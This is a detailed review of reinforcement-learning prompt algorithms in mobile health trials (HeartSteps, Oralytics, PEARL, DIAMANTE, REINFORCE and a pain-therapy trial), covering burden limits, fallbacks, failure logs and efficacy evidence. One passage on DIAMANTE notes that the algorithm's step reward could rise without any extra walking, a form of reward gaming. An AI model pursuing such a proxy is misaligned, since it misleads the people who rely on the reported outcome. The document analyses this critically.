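The app did not know in advance how long each person would sit, so the algorithm had to adjust the probability of sending a message during each four-hour block to stay within the budget. Each block had 48 decision times and a budget of half a message on average. If the app had known that a person would be sitting at 20 of those times, it could have met the budget by using a probability of 0.025 at each of the 20.

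Meng and colleagues conclude that HeartSteps met both targets on average across the 82 participants they analysed, but not for every individual. The app sent 10,137 messages over 9,423 days, or about 1.1 a day, including days when people were seldom eligible to receive one. An average limit also protects people less than a maximum does. The rule that left an hour between notifications stopped messages from arriving in quick succession.

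The trial also shows why an app should send no prompts when data are missing. From 15 February to 9 April 2020, a server error stopped step counts from reaching the system. Under the third condition above, the app should have treated everyone as unavailable then. The researchers lost 1,893 days of data, but this was safer than prompting people without knowing whether they were sitting.

The researchers made the mistake of recording only whether a person was available, not which of the four conditions had applied. Nobody can now check how often each rule prevented a message or whether one of them failed, which would matter more in a riskier intervention.

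HeartSteps II, a separate year-long study that used the same algorithm for walking suggestions, also limited weekly activity goals with a simple rule. Spruijt-Metz, Marlin and colleagues (2022) explain in *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* that the app set each week's goal at 20 minutes more than the person had managed the week before, up to 150 minutes. Someone who was ill and managed only ten minutes would get a goal of 30 the next week. Participants could change the goal, and only they could raise it above 150.

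### Was the personalization real?

An algorithm that makes random choices and learns from noisy data will seem to find patterns even where there are none. For some HeartSteps users, the algorithm predicted on almost every day that a prompt would be worthwhile. For others, its predictions depended strongly on their location. Ghosh and colleagues used up to 90 days of data from each of 91 users to test whether such patterns could have arisen by chance.

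The researchers first fitted a model to each person's data, then removed the effect they wanted to test. For example, to test whether prompts helped, they set the benefit to zero and kept the person's actual contexts and the unexplained variation in their steps. They then reran the learning algorithm 500 times on these artificial data. If the reruns often produced as many striking patterns as the real trial, those in the trial could easily be due to chance.

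| Apparent pattern | Users with enough data | Users who showed it | Simulated trials with at least as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts nearly always or nearly never worthwhile | 63 | 18 | about 20% |
| Prompts nearly always worthwhile | 63 | 17 | none |
| Prompts nearly never worthwhile | 63 | 1 | all |
| Benefit depends on how variable recent activity was | 60 | 39 | none |
| Benefit depends on location | 12 | 7 | none |
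| Benefit depends on recent use of the app | 43 | 4 | nearly all |

The first row is misleading because it combines two opposite results. Chance alone produced many users for whom prompts seemed useless, but never as many as 17 for whom they seemed useful nearly all the time. The algorithm therefore probably learned that many people benefited. It also seems to have learned that prompts worked better when a person's activity at that time of day had been less variable than usual. The team had expected app use to matter as well, but found no evidence that the algorithm had learned anything from it.

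The result for location is based on only 12 people, because most users had too few days with decisions both at home or work and in other places. The test also assumes that the model of the reward is correct and that most of a person's contexts would have been the same whatever prompts they received. It evaluates what the algorithm learned to predict, and an algorithm can learn a real pattern without getting people to walk more than they would have with random prompts. Only a comparison between learned and random messages can establish whether people walked more.

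### Rewarding how people feel about exercise

V2's reward covered only the next 30 minutes, but the purpose of the app is to help people stay active for years. Gazi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)*, cite evidence that people's feelings about exercise are a better guide to whether they keep it up than short bursts of activity are. The next version of HeartSteps therefore aims to improve those feelings. (They call it V3, a name that Meng and colleagues use for the earlier 270-day trial.)

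Liu, Cho and colleagues (2026) designed the algorithm for this version for a trial called ADAPT, which was scheduled to begin in fall 2026. They describe the algorithm in *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance*. The pilot study's registration, copied on Veeva, specifies 60 patients who were completing or had recently completed cardiac rehabilitation. In the main trial, 75 participants will use the learning algorithm for 36 weeks. The algorithm will decide twice a day from Monday to Saturday whether to send a suggestion, and its reward will be a weekly questionnaire score for how the person feels about being active.

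ADAPT keeps the probability of a suggestion between 0.1 and 0.9, so its ceiling is higher than V2's. But with only 12 decisions a week, participants will receive at most 10.8 suggestions a week on average, compared with 28 in V2. Reducing the number of decisions limits the burden more than any plausible ceiling would. Participants can also turn suggestions off temporarily, and the algorithm then cannot send any.

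ADAPT also accounts for burden differently from V2, which counted recent prompts and estimated their later negative effects. ADAPT estimates how useful each person finds the app, based on their survey answers and how often they complete surveys, view pages and wear the tracker. In its model, a suggestion improves how people feel about exercise, but too many suggestions make the app seem less useful, which then affects how they feel about exercise in later weeks.

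Some of the candidate algorithms add the estimated usefulness *e* to the reward. With *b* as the estimated questionnaire score, *w* as the week and *γ* as the weight given to the following week, the reward becomes

*R*(*w* + 1) = *b*(*w* + 1) + *γe*(*w* + 1) − *e*(*w*).

A fall in usefulness lowers the reward immediately, which gives the algorithm a warning of burden before the person's feelings about exercise are affected. But when the algorithm adds up the discounted rewards over an unlimited number of weeks, the usefulness terms cancel out except for the starting value, so the best long-run policy is the same as without them.

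The evidence of burden is sparse, so Liu and colleagues estimate the usefulness model from an earlier trial and keep its coefficients fixed. The estimate for each person changes as new data arrive, but the algorithm cannot learn from those data that one patient tires of suggestions much faster than another. The model also treats an unanswered survey as a sign of disengagement, but a heart patient may have stopped answering because of illness. That possibility is a good reason for a person to follow up instead of relying on the algorithm.

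### Reminders for people trying to eat less salt

The LowSalt4Life 2 app, described earlier, limits burden mainly by sending reminders only when people arrive at a grocery store or restaurant. Gonzalez and colleagues expected two to four arrivals a week, so even with the fixed 80% chance of a reminder at each arrival in the first two months, people would get only about two or three reminders a week.

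With so few arrivals, the algorithm learns slowly. The team considered monthly updates but found the computing costs too high, which is partly why each person gets only two updates. If someone tires of the reminders in the third month, the algorithm can't learn from that until the fourth. Its use of recent app activity offers some protection in the meantime. If it has already found that reminders rarely work on people who haven't opened the app in the past week, it can send fewer to someone who stops using the app.

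The updates also had to work without anyone repairing them during the trial. If every participant who received a reminder in very cold weather opened the app and nobody else did, an ordinary logistic regression could not produce a finite estimate. Gonzalez and colleagues used priors that pull extreme estimates towards moderate values, so the model can still produce probabilities from a small number of arrivals. Other trials have also prepared fallback methods in case an update fails altogether.

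## The Oralytics toothbrushing trial: monitoring and backup plans

Oralytics is a phone app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth well. Some of the researchers behind HeartSteps helped develop it, and it uses a similar algorithm to decide when to send prompts. The team planned in detail for software failures and later published a dated list of those that occurred.

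*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the main trial, which ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles. Each patient received an electric toothbrush with sensors and took part for 70 days. Twice a day, the algorithm decided whether to send a prompt around the patient's usual brushing time, making 140 decisions per patient. Every Sunday, it updated its estimates using data from all participants. Everyone had the learning algorithm, so there was no control group.

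A separate program picked prewritten prompts at random, so the algorithm had no influence over their wording (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024, *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*). Some prompts announced a gift for the participant or a favourite charity, and others contained a question or feedback on recent brushing.

### An algorithm that had to run on its own

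The US National Institutes of Health, which funded the trial, requires researchers to register a trial's design in advance. In Oralytics, the algorithm was part of the treatment, so the team had to register its rules too. The algorithm's estimates could change every week because the registered design included the procedure for updating them. But if the developers had rewritten the rules halfway through, early and late participants would have received different treatments, and other scientists could not have known exactly what the trial had tested.

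The team therefore had to decide, before the trial began, what the system would do when something failed. They also needed methods simple enough to run for months without adjustment, which is one reason they chose a contextual bandit.

### Charging for prompts

The reward starts from a brushing score, measured in seconds:

*Q* = min(*B* − *P*, 180)

*B* is the time spent brushing and *P* is the time spent pressing too hard. The 180-second limit stops the algorithm from gaining anything by encouraging people to brush for too long.

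This score alone would give a contextual bandit no reason to hold back when people were getting tired of prompts. A more complex algorithm could learn how prompts affect later responses, but 140 noisy observations per person are too few for that. The team instead subtracted a cost *C* from the score whenever the algorithm sent a prompt to someone who had recently received many:

*R* = *Q* − *C*

*Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the final values for the penalty. It is 80 seconds if the person's recent brushing score averages more than 111 seconds and they were prompted at more than half of recent decision times. It increases by 40 seconds for anyone prompted at more than 80% of those times. The brushing score and the prompting rate are both averaged over the past week, with more weight on recent days.

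| Recent brushing score | Recent share of prompts | Cost of another prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 60% | 0 |
| 60 seconds | 90% | 40 seconds |
| 120 seconds | 40% | 0 |
| 120 seconds | 60% | 80 seconds |
| 120 seconds | 90% | 120 seconds |

People who already brush well face a lower threshold because the team expected prompts to annoy them sooner.

The evidence for these values is thin. In *Reward Design for an Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues simulated users who responded less to prompts after receiving too many and recovered if the algorithm then sent fewer. An algorithm with no cost term did worst in every simulated setting. However, the simulated users became less responsive at exactly the thresholds that trigger the cost, so the test favoured this design.

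Based on the simulations, the team first set both penalties at 100 seconds. A pilot study with nine people then suggested that those who had received more prompts brushed longer, which would make a penalty unnecessary. But the data also suggested that a prompt immediately made people brush less well, which the team considered nonsensical. The team did not fully trust either result, so it reduced the penalties without removing them.

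The penalty probably had little influence during the trial. About three quarters of the time, participants had received prompts at no more than 45% of recent decision times, which is too few for any penalty to apply.

### Smoothing the odds

Ordinary Thompson sampling can make a trial hard to repeat. If prompts have no effect in some situation, the probability of sending one does not settle on one value as data accumulate, because it depends on whether chance has pushed the estimated benefit slightly above or below zero. One run of the trial might send prompts 10% of the time in that situation, and another run with the same design might send them 90% of the time.

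Oralytics replaces the sharp cut-off at zero with a gradual curve. For a benefit of *x* seconds, the chance of a prompt is

*ρ*(*x*) = 0.2 + 0.6/(1 + 3e^(−0.515*x*)).

The algorithm averages this chance over its posterior distribution for *x*. If the posterior puts all its weight on prompts having no effect, the chance is 0.35. (The design paper gives 0.3, which would require a 5 in place of the 3.) Repeated trials in which prompts have no effect therefore all end up with similar chances. The chance rises to 0.69 if all the weight is on a benefit of five seconds and falls to 0.21 if it is all on a loss of five seconds.

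The curve also keeps the chance of a prompt between 0.2 and 0.8, which is a form of probability clipping. Over 70 days, these limits allow an average of 28 to 112 prompts per person. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants received about 48.

### Rehearsing the trial in simulation

Before the main trial, the team tested candidate algorithms on simulated participants modelled on 31 people from an earlier study. Those people had used the same kind of brushing sensors but received no prompts, so the team had to invent the effect of a prompt. They made it small compared with other influences on brushing, such as the time of day.

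The team created 12 versions of the simulation by combining two effect sizes, three degrees of habituation, and brushing habits that either did or did not change during the study. The simulated participants joined a few at a time and sometimes did not open the app, as the team expected real participants to do.

The most important choice was between one policy for everyone, based on pooled data, and a separate policy for each person. A separate policy can fit an unusual person better, but it can learn only from that person's data. Pooling gave higher average brushing scores in all 12 versions. With the settings used in the trial, the gain was between 0.4 and 1.2 seconds. The team chose weekly updates because they did about as well as daily ones and made the later analysis easier. For the odds of a prompt, a steeper curve did very slightly better, but the team chose a gentler one because it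 would give the later analysis more statistical power.

None of these simulations allowed a prompt to immediately worsen someone's brushing. This assumption is reasonable for toothbrushing, but simulations that rule out a harm cannot test whether an algorithm would avoid it. A team working on medication or mood would need to simulate people who respond badly to prompts.

### A schedule for the next 70 days

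The server could send new decisions to a phone only when the participant opened the app, and the team could not expect people to do that several times a day. Every morning, the server therefore prepared a schedule for each person for the next 70 days. The first day's decisions used current information. For the rest of the first two weeks, the algorithm used the person's latest brushing average and assumed they had not opened the app. After that, every decision had a fixed 50% chance of sending a prompt. The phone downloaded the latest schedule whenever the person opened the app.

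Staff also texted anyone who had not opened the app for five days, and called them if they still had not opened it five days later.

The schedule made one of the trial's three fallback methods possible:

- If a phone did not receive a new schedule, it followed the last one it had downloaded.
- If the server could not calculate a schedule in the normal way, it gave every decision a 50% chance of a prompt.
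- If data were missing or malformed, the server stored what it had but left it out of the weekly update.

The first two methods keep sending prompts when something fails. HeartSteps instead stopped its messages about sitting when data from the watch were missing. The right choice depends on whether an unnecessary prompt is worse than a missed one. An unnecessary reminder to brush does little harm, and random prompts still provide useful data.

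Even so, a 50% backup probability seems high. The algorithm sent prompts at only 34% of decision times on average, so someone who had not opened the app for more than two weeks would start getting more prompts than a typical participant. Some of these people had probably lost interest in the app, and a lower probability would have suited them better.

### Red, yellow and green problems

Trella and colleagues use the term "algorithm fidelity" to mean the algorithm's duty to safeguard participants and keep the trial's data usable, though in practice this duty falls to the developers. An algorithm can burden people with too many prompts or deprive them of the intended benefit by sending too few. Its software can also drain a phone's battery or fill its storage.

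Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation*, recommend that teams list possible problems in advance and sort them by severity:

| Severity | Effect | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Harms participants' experience or makes data unusable | A person gets far too many prompts | Immediate repair |
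| Yellow | Stops the algorithm from learning or personalizing | Data from the app are missing | Immediate alert, less urgent repair |
| Green | Could distort later analysis if nobody records it | A program restarts | Written record of the time, cause and people affected |

Fallback methods turn some red problems into yellow ones. For example, if the server crashes, people can still get prompts from a schedule stored on their phones. Other red problems have no fallback. A team may not discover that someone has received too many prompts in a week until the week is over, and data that the system failed to save has no obvious substitute.

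Every day, staff checked a dashboard for participants who had received too many or too few prompts, and they were to contact the engineers if anyone was outside the limits. The developers of MiWaves, an app for reducing cannabis use, automated this check, but the Oralytics team had too little time to do so. Trella and colleagues report that neither team found its algorithm assigning an unreasonable number of prompts.

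### What failed, and what caught it

| Failure | Participants affected | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's server down, 16–17 November 2023 | 23 | Automatic alert, stored schedules |
| Algorithm's server down, 24–25 January 2024 | 24 | Automatic alert, stored schedules |
| Lost connection to the database, on three occasions | 1, 1 and 5 | Automatic alert, 50% chance of a prompt |
| Request limit exceeded, November 2023 | 1 | Automatic alert, data left out of the update |
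| Malformed app data, December 2023 | 1 | Automatic alert, data left out of the update |
| Blank schedules sent to phones | Some | Staff noticed, but no fallback worked |
| Data saved incorrectly | 7 | None |
| Prompts sent outside the 70-day period | 10 | None |

The two server outages affected the most people but probably did little harm. Phones kept following their stored schedules, which were only a day or two old for anyone who opened the app regularly. Even if every affected person lost two days of new schedules, those days would make up less than 2% of all the days people spent in the trial.

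The request limit became a problem as the trial grew, so a pilot with nine people could hardly have revealed it. The algorithm's server requested app-use data from another program, which returned no data for requests above a certain number per minute. The algorithm then lacked some of the information it needed about a participant. An automatic check detected the empty response and immediately emailed the engineers, who found a more efficient way to request the data. The fallback was still necessary because the failure recurred on six consecutive days.

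The blank schedules were harder to detect because the algorithm was working correctly. The program that passed schedules to the phones did not wait long enough to receive them all, so it sent some people blank ones. The stored schedules did not help, presumably because the phones treated a blank schedule as a new one. Staff noticed that only a few participants had any prompts scheduled, and the engineers fixed the fault the next business day.

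The team classified this as a green problem, apparently because the fault lay outside the algorithm. But the people affected stopped getting prompts, just as they would have in a red problem. It would make more sense to classify failures by their effect on participants than by the program that caused them. An automatic check for blank schedules would also have been simple to add.

Trella and colleagues had to exclude seven people, 9% of their participants, from their analysis because those participants' data had been saved incorrectly. They describe the cause only as an engineering issue. The fallback methods did not protect against this error because they cover the choice of prompts and the weekly updates but not data storage.

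Gullapalli and colleagues excluded ten participants, who may include some of the seven, from their later analysis because synchronization problems had caused prompts to arrive outside the intended 70 days. The backup schedule may have contributed. A schedule downloaded on a participant's 60th day would run until day 129, so a phone that then lost contact with the server could have kept sending prompts for weeks after the person had finished the trial. An end date stored on the phone would have prevented that.

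Many prompts also came too late. The app timed them using the brushing habits participants reported at the start, and the team never updated those times. In 1,808 cases, a participant received a prompt and brushed in the same half of the day, and in 47.6% of these cases they brushed before the prompt arrived. The monitoring system could not have flagged this as a fault because the software was working as designed.

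### Did the algorithm learn?

After the trial, Trella and colleagues built a new simulation from the data of the 72 remaining participants and used it to reconsider their decision to pool data across participants. The average brushing score was 69.72 seconds with pooling and 69.38 seconds with a separate policy for each person. This difference of about a third of a second is roughly five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in the simulation. At the 25th percentile of participants, the scores were almost identical, at 43.05 and 43.02 seconds. Pooling therefore raised scores very little, but it does not seem to have lowered scores for people who brushed poorly.

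The researchers also examined whether the algorithm had learned when prompts help. They applied the resampling method developed for HeartSteps to 16 situations and highlight three results:

- The algorithm learned that prompts helped in the evening when a person had been brushing poorly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. This pattern was stronger than chance would explain.
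- It learned that prompts did not help in the morning when a person had been brushing well, had received more prompts and had opened the app the day before. This pattern also survived the test.
- In another situation, prompts appeared to become more effective as the trial went on, but simulations in which prompts had no effect there produced very similar patterns.

The paper describes this last situation inconsistently, as a morning with poor brushing in one place and an evening with good brushing in another. In both versions, the person had received several prompts and had not opened the app the day before.

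The two remaining patterns are plausible, since people who already brush well and use the app have less to gain from a reminder. As in HeartSteps, these patterns are evidence only about the algorithm's predictions. The trial's primary analysis, which the team specified in advance and left out of this evaluation, tests whether prompts improved the brushing that followed. Because every participant had the learning algorithm, the trial cannot directly compare it with sending prompts at random.

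### Making the algorithm's decisions traceable

*Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) describes a general procedure based on experience with Oralytics, HeartSteps and MiWaves. Developers first test candidate algorithms on simulated users, often called digital twins, built from earlier data. Before the trial, they test the whole system with artificial data and a small pilot. During the trial, they record every input, decision, update and random number, as well as the software version, so that anyone can later reconstruct what the algorithm did.

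The Oralytics team recalculated the algorithm's estimates after each update and confirmed that they matched the records. This check was impossible for some decisions in one HeartSteps trial because late-arriving step counts overwrote the estimates the algorithm had used. The workflow therefore recommends storing both the late step counts and the original estimates.

The Oralytics trial used a commercial toothbrush that could not store data, so the trial permanently lost some brushing data when the toothbrush failed to send it to the server. A missing record could then look like a missed brushing session unless the system distinguished the two.

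Under the workflow, developers should not change the algorithm's rules during a trial in response to results they dislike, but they may fix a bug if they test the new version and record when it came into use. Without that exception, the reproducibility requirement could force a team to keep running software they knew was faulty.

### The second trial

The team planned a second phase of Oralytics, a randomized controlled trial, for spring 2025. Gullapalli and colleagues describe an ongoing randomized trial of an oral health app, which is probably this second phase. The trial's software tries to avoid late prompts by learning when each person usually brushes.

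The new method predicts the next brushing time and schedules the prompt before it. In one version, the prompt comes earlier when the prediction is less certain, so it is less likely to arrive after the person has brushed. Gullapalli and colleagues tested the method on data from the first trial. The original prompt times fell within the three hours before brushing in 43% of cases, compared with 52% to 54% for the best learned times. With a five-hour limit, the figures were 53% for the original times and 70% to 71% for the best learned times. The learned times also did better in preliminary results from the new trial. These results measure only how well the prompts are timed, and better timing matters only if it improves brushing.

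## Does learning help? Trials of learned against fixed or random support

Neither HeartSteps V2 nor Oralytics could show whether learned prompts work better than random ones. This also matters for safety, because if learning adds nothing, a fixed or random schedule works as well without the risk that an algorithm drifts towards a harmful pattern. Four randomized trials offer some evidence. Two encouraged people to walk, one reminded people to take diabetes pills, and one used an algorithm to ration therapists' time among people with chronic back pain.

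### PEARL: three ways to choose a nudge

The largest of the four is PEARL, which Google ran among users of its Fitbit activity trackers. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2025), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)*, report that 13,463 American adults joined between February and June 2024, all of whom said they averaged fewer than 8,000 steps a day. For 60 days, a control group received no nudges. The other three groups received one message a day in the Fitbit app, drawn from the same bank:

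- In the random group, chance determined the theme of the message and the time of day.
- In the fixed group, people answered a questionnaire at the start about what kept them from being active, and themes that addressed their main obstacles came up more often.
- In the learned group, a contextual bandit chose the theme and the time.

The bandit had 12 options, each combining one of six themes with one of two delivery times. It could not write its own messages, send a second one or skip a day. Its reward was the person's step count over the next 24 hours, relative to their usual count. It chose the option it estimated to be best 70% or 80% of the time and otherwise picked one of the 12 at random, so every option had at least a 1.7% chance of being chosen.

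The table shows how much more daily steps increased from the month before the trial in one group than in another. The 95% intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Comparison | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned nudges against none | 296 (140 to 452) | 210 (46 to 374) |
| Learned against random | 218 (64 to 372) | 147 (−15 to 309) |
| Learned against fixed | 238 (86 to 390) | 135 (−25 to 295) |
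| Random against none | 78 (−79 to 234) | 63 (−102 to 228) |
| Fixed against none | 58 (−97 to 212) | 75 (−87 to 237) |

Unlike the control group, the learned group both received nudges and had them chosen by an algorithm. Random nudges alone added an estimated 78 steps in the first month, so learning can account for only the other 218 of the 296 steps that learned nudges added. A trial that compared learned nudges only with no nudges could not have separated the effect of learning from the effect of being nudged.

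A trial without a control group, like the HeartSteps pilot, would have overstated the benefit even more, because people who received no nudges also walked nearly 400 more steps a day in the first month than before the trial. That was more than half the rise in the learned group.

The comparison with random nudges measures the value of learning, but not of personalization. The algorithm sent more afternoon nudges than random selection did, and more messages about people's ability to be active. If those work better for nearly everyone, a rule that favoured them for all users would do as well as the algorithm. Testing this would require a fifth group that received the best single schedule for the average person. The fixed group can't serve as this comparison, because its questionnaire-based rule did no better than chance. Some of its most frequent messages assumed that people had pavements or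 stairs nearby, and users disliked these messages.

Lee and colleagues chose the second month as the main test, with four comparisons: learned versus random nudges, learned versus fixed, fixed versus random, and random versus none. None of the four differences was statistically significant. The estimated second-month benefit of learned over random nudges, 147 steps, is compatible with both no benefit and the full first-month benefit, so it is unclear from this trial whether the effect faded.

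A journal accepted *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) in August 2026. For the second month, the abstract of the accepted version gives only the comparison with the control group. It concludes that the adaptive approach "outperformed static behavioral rules". That was true in the first month, but the evidence is inconclusive at the time point the team had picked in advance.

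Exploration reduced the benefit. If randomly chosen nudges worked equally well in both groups, the 218 extra steps all came from the 70% to 80% of nudges that followed the algorithm's best estimate. Without exploration, the gain would have been about 270 to 310 steps, but the algorithm could not have learned which nudges to send.

The analysis covered 7,711 people, 57% of those who enrolled (the paper reports 68%). It excluded people whose trackers showed they were already walking more than 8,000 steps a day, which doesn't bias the comparison because it depends only on activity before the trial. It also excluded anyone without at least seven days of 500 steps or more in each month. This could introduce bias, since nudges might affect whether people keep wearing the tracker. The analysis included 59% of the learned and fixed groups, 57% of the random group and 55% of the control group. These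 gaps are too small to explain the first-month result. The extra people retained make up about 6% of the learned group, and they would have had to improve by over 4,500 steps more than everyone else to produce the difference of 296 steps.

Users' own opinions are weaker evidence. Only 28% of the people analysed completed the exit survey. Among respondents, 37% of the learned group rated the customization of their nudges favourably, compared with 27% of the random group. In the control group, 11% of respondents also gave a favourable rating, although they had received no nudges.

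### DIAMANTE: a larger effect on weaker evidence

*Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (Aguilera, 2024) reports a much larger benefit. The DIAMANTE trial sent text messages for 24 weeks to people with diabetes and symptoms of depression. The pandemic disrupted recruitment in San Francisco's public clinics, so the team also recruited online. The analysis included 168 people instead of the planned 276.

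All participants received a weekly text asking about their mood, and the control group received nothing else. The other two groups could also receive up to two texts a day, one with feedback on their steps and one with encouragement. In the random group, the category of each text was chosen at random. In the learned group, Thompson sampling chose the two categories each morning, along with one of four times of day. The options included sending no feedback or no encouragement. The algorithm was designed to increase the person's steps over the coming day.

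| Group | Estimated daily steps at the start | Gain over 168 days | Estimated daily steps at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned messages | 3,197 | 606 (19%) | 3,803 |
| Random messages | 3,698 | 59 (1.6%) | 3,757 |
| Control | 3,480 | 136 (3.9%) | 3,616 |

The learned group gained about 550 more steps than the random group (95% interval 270 to 830) and about 470 more than the control group (190 to 750). But it started lowest, averaging 2,277 steps on the first day, compared with 3,471 and 3,701 in the other two groups. By the end, it was only 46 steps ahead of the random group. The differences at the start were probably due to chance, and people who happen to start below their usual level tend to return to it whatever messages they get. Part of the 19% may therefore be recovery from an unusually low start.

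The intervals are also too narrow, because the statistical model gave each person their own average but assumed that everyone in a group followed the same trend. But some people get fitter over six months and others fall ill. If these individual trends had a standard deviation of about 1,300 steps, the advantage over random messages would no longer be statistically significant. That much variation is plausible, since people's averages had a standard deviation of more than 2,000 steps.

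The team required at least 28 days of step data, reasoning that the algorithm needed that much to personalize its messages. This rule removed only three people, though in principle it is a serious flaw, because someone who deletes the app after two weeks of annoying texts disappears from the results. The team also excluded six people with no data, five with implausibly high counts and 13 who never installed the app or deleted it immediately. Altogether it left out 27 of the 195 people recruited, far fewer than in PEARL. The learned group's low starting point is a larger problem, though it would worry me more if the 28-day rule had removed dozens of people.

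The learned group received more texts than the group sent random messages, about 1.85 a day compared with 1.56. It went without feedback on 6% of days and without encouragement on 9%, compared with 20% and 24% in the random group. Some of its advantage may come from the extra texts, which a fixed rule could also have sent.

The reward could also rise without any extra walking. Phones counted the steps, and the team gave no instructions about carrying them. A text that reports yesterday's step count may prompt someone to keep the phone in a pocket, where it records more of the steps they already take. The algorithm could not distinguish this from extra walking, and it sent such texts more often than random selection did.

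The benefit also depended on how people were recruited. Among the 63 clinic patients, steps in the learned group rose by 31%, significantly more than in the other groups. Among the 105 people recruited online, they rose by 12%, which was not significantly different from the change in either comparison group.

### REINFORCE: learned messages or none

The REINFORCE trial tried to help people with type 2 diabetes take their pills more regularly. Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024) randomized 60 patients at a Massachusetts hospital, 29 to text messages personalized by reinforcement learning and 31 to no messages, and reported the results in *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*. Everyone kept their pills in electronic bottles that recorded each opening.

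Every day for six months, a contextual bandit chose the kind of text to send. It could vary five features, such as whether the text stressed the benefits of taking the pills or the dangers of missing them, and whether it mentioned loved ones. The researchers had written 128 texts, and the system picked at random among those that matched. The reward was the share of the previous day's doses that the patient had taken.

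Patients with learned texts took 74.3% of their doses on average, and those without texts took 67.7%. The raw difference of 6.6 percentage points has a 95% interval of roughly −9 to 22. After adjusting for differences between the groups, including education and the number of diabetes drugs, the researchers estimated a benefit of 13.6 points (1.7 to 27.1). Adjustment is legitimate, but this result needs confirmation in a larger trial because the estimate roughly doubled and became significant only after adjustment. The team had planned for a standard deviation of 12.5 points, but it was actually about 30. With that much variation, an unadjusted comparison of 60 patients has only about a 25% chance of detecting a 10-point benefit.

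Even if the benefit is real, the trial can't show that learning caused it. Lauffenburger and colleagues acknowledge this, and explain that they left out a group with generic messages partly to test the highest possible efficacy. In an exploratory analysis, 16 of the 29 patients responded about equally well to all kinds of text. An algorithm would have had little to learn about those patients, which gives some reason to doubt that learning produced the benefit.

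### Rationing therapists' time

In the chronic pain trial, the algorithm adjusted how much time patients had with a therapist. The 278 patients, from the US Department of Veterans Affairs health system, had ten weeks of cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches skills for coping with pain. The comparison group was offered a 45-minute phone call with a therapist every week. For the other patients, the algorithm recommended one of three options each week: the same 45-minute call, a 15-minute call, or an automated call with a recorded message from a therapist.

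The protocol, *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools* (Piette, Krein and colleagues, 2016), had every patient start with a full session. Those who made progress would move to less intensive options, and those who needed more help would move back. The algorithm learned from each patient's response and from those of similar patients. In the team's simulations, patients with more missing data moved more slowly to the less intensive options. This is a sensible default because a patient who has stopped reporting may be doing badly.

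The planned reward was the daily step count. By the time of the trial, according to Healio's *For chronic pain, AI-assisted therapy may be just as good as standard* (2022), the reward also included how much pain interfered with the patient's life. With step count alone, a patient who walked more despite worsening pain would have counted as a success and could have lost therapist time.

The main outcome was a disability score from 0 to 24, where lower is better. The trial's abstract, which Neuroscience News reprinted, gives these results:

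| Outcome | Learned allocation | Weekly 45-minute calls |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in disability score, 3 months | −0.72 (−2.06 to 0.62) | – |
| Difference in disability score, 6 months | −1.24 (−2.48 to 0) | – |
| Meaningful improvement in disability, 6 months | 37% | 19% |
| Meaningful improvement in pain, 6 months | 29% | 17% |

The trial met its aim of showing that the cheaper programme was not appreciably worse. At three months, the largest disadvantage within the interval was 0.62 points. Patients in the learned group were also more likely to complete all ten weeks (82% versus 57%), probably in part because short, automated sessions are easier to fit in.

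The abstract reports that therapist time was less than half that of standard therapy. Healio quotes a lower figure from the paper, 30% of the time needed for weekly 45-minute sessions, or 13.5 minutes per patient per week. Giving every patient a weekly 15-minute call would take a similar amount, 33%. The trial had no group that received only short calls and none with randomly chosen session types, so it can't show whether the algorithm directed therapists to the patients who needed them or whether most patients need less therapy than the guidelines recommend. Either finding would be useful to a health system, but only the first would be a benefit of learning.

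### What the trials reported about harm

| Trial | Most the algorithm could do | How participants could stop it | Adverse events |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEARL | Send one nudge a day | Dismiss the nudge or leave the study | Not mentioned |
| DIAMANTE | Send two texts a day | Reply "STOP" or "PARAR" | Not mentioned |
| REINFORCE | Send one text a day | No stop command described | Not mentioned in the main paper |
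| Chronic pain | Replace a therapist's call with a recording | No override described in the abstract | Not mentioned in the abstract |

The teams took some precautions before the algorithms started. DIAMANTE excluded people who were pregnant or unable to walk. In REINFORCE, researchers needed the agreement of each patient's endocrinologist before approaching the patient. PEARL's recruitment survey asked people whether a doctor had advised them against exercise, according to Android Central's *Fitbit looks to keep users active through 'Walk Mate' notifications*. Lee and colleagues do not discuss this question or say how many people it ruled out.

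Texts and nudges are unlikely to cause serious injury, but each trial had a foreseeable harm to look for. About a fifth of the feedback texts in DIAMANTE told people whether they had reached their goal, such as "Yesterday, you did not reach your goal". That could be discouraging for someone with depression. The algorithm's reward was based on steps, not mood, so the algorithm would have kept sending such a text if it got people walking. The trial asked every group a weekly mood question, which could have shown whether the learned messages made anyone feel worse, but the published results cover only steps.

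Some of the diabetes drugs in REINFORCE can lower blood sugar too far, so a programme that gets people to take more of them should count episodes of low blood sugar. In the pain trial, the patients most at risk were those who got a recording when they needed a therapist. An average disability score may not show that a few people deteriorated, and the share who got worse would be more informative here than the share who improved.

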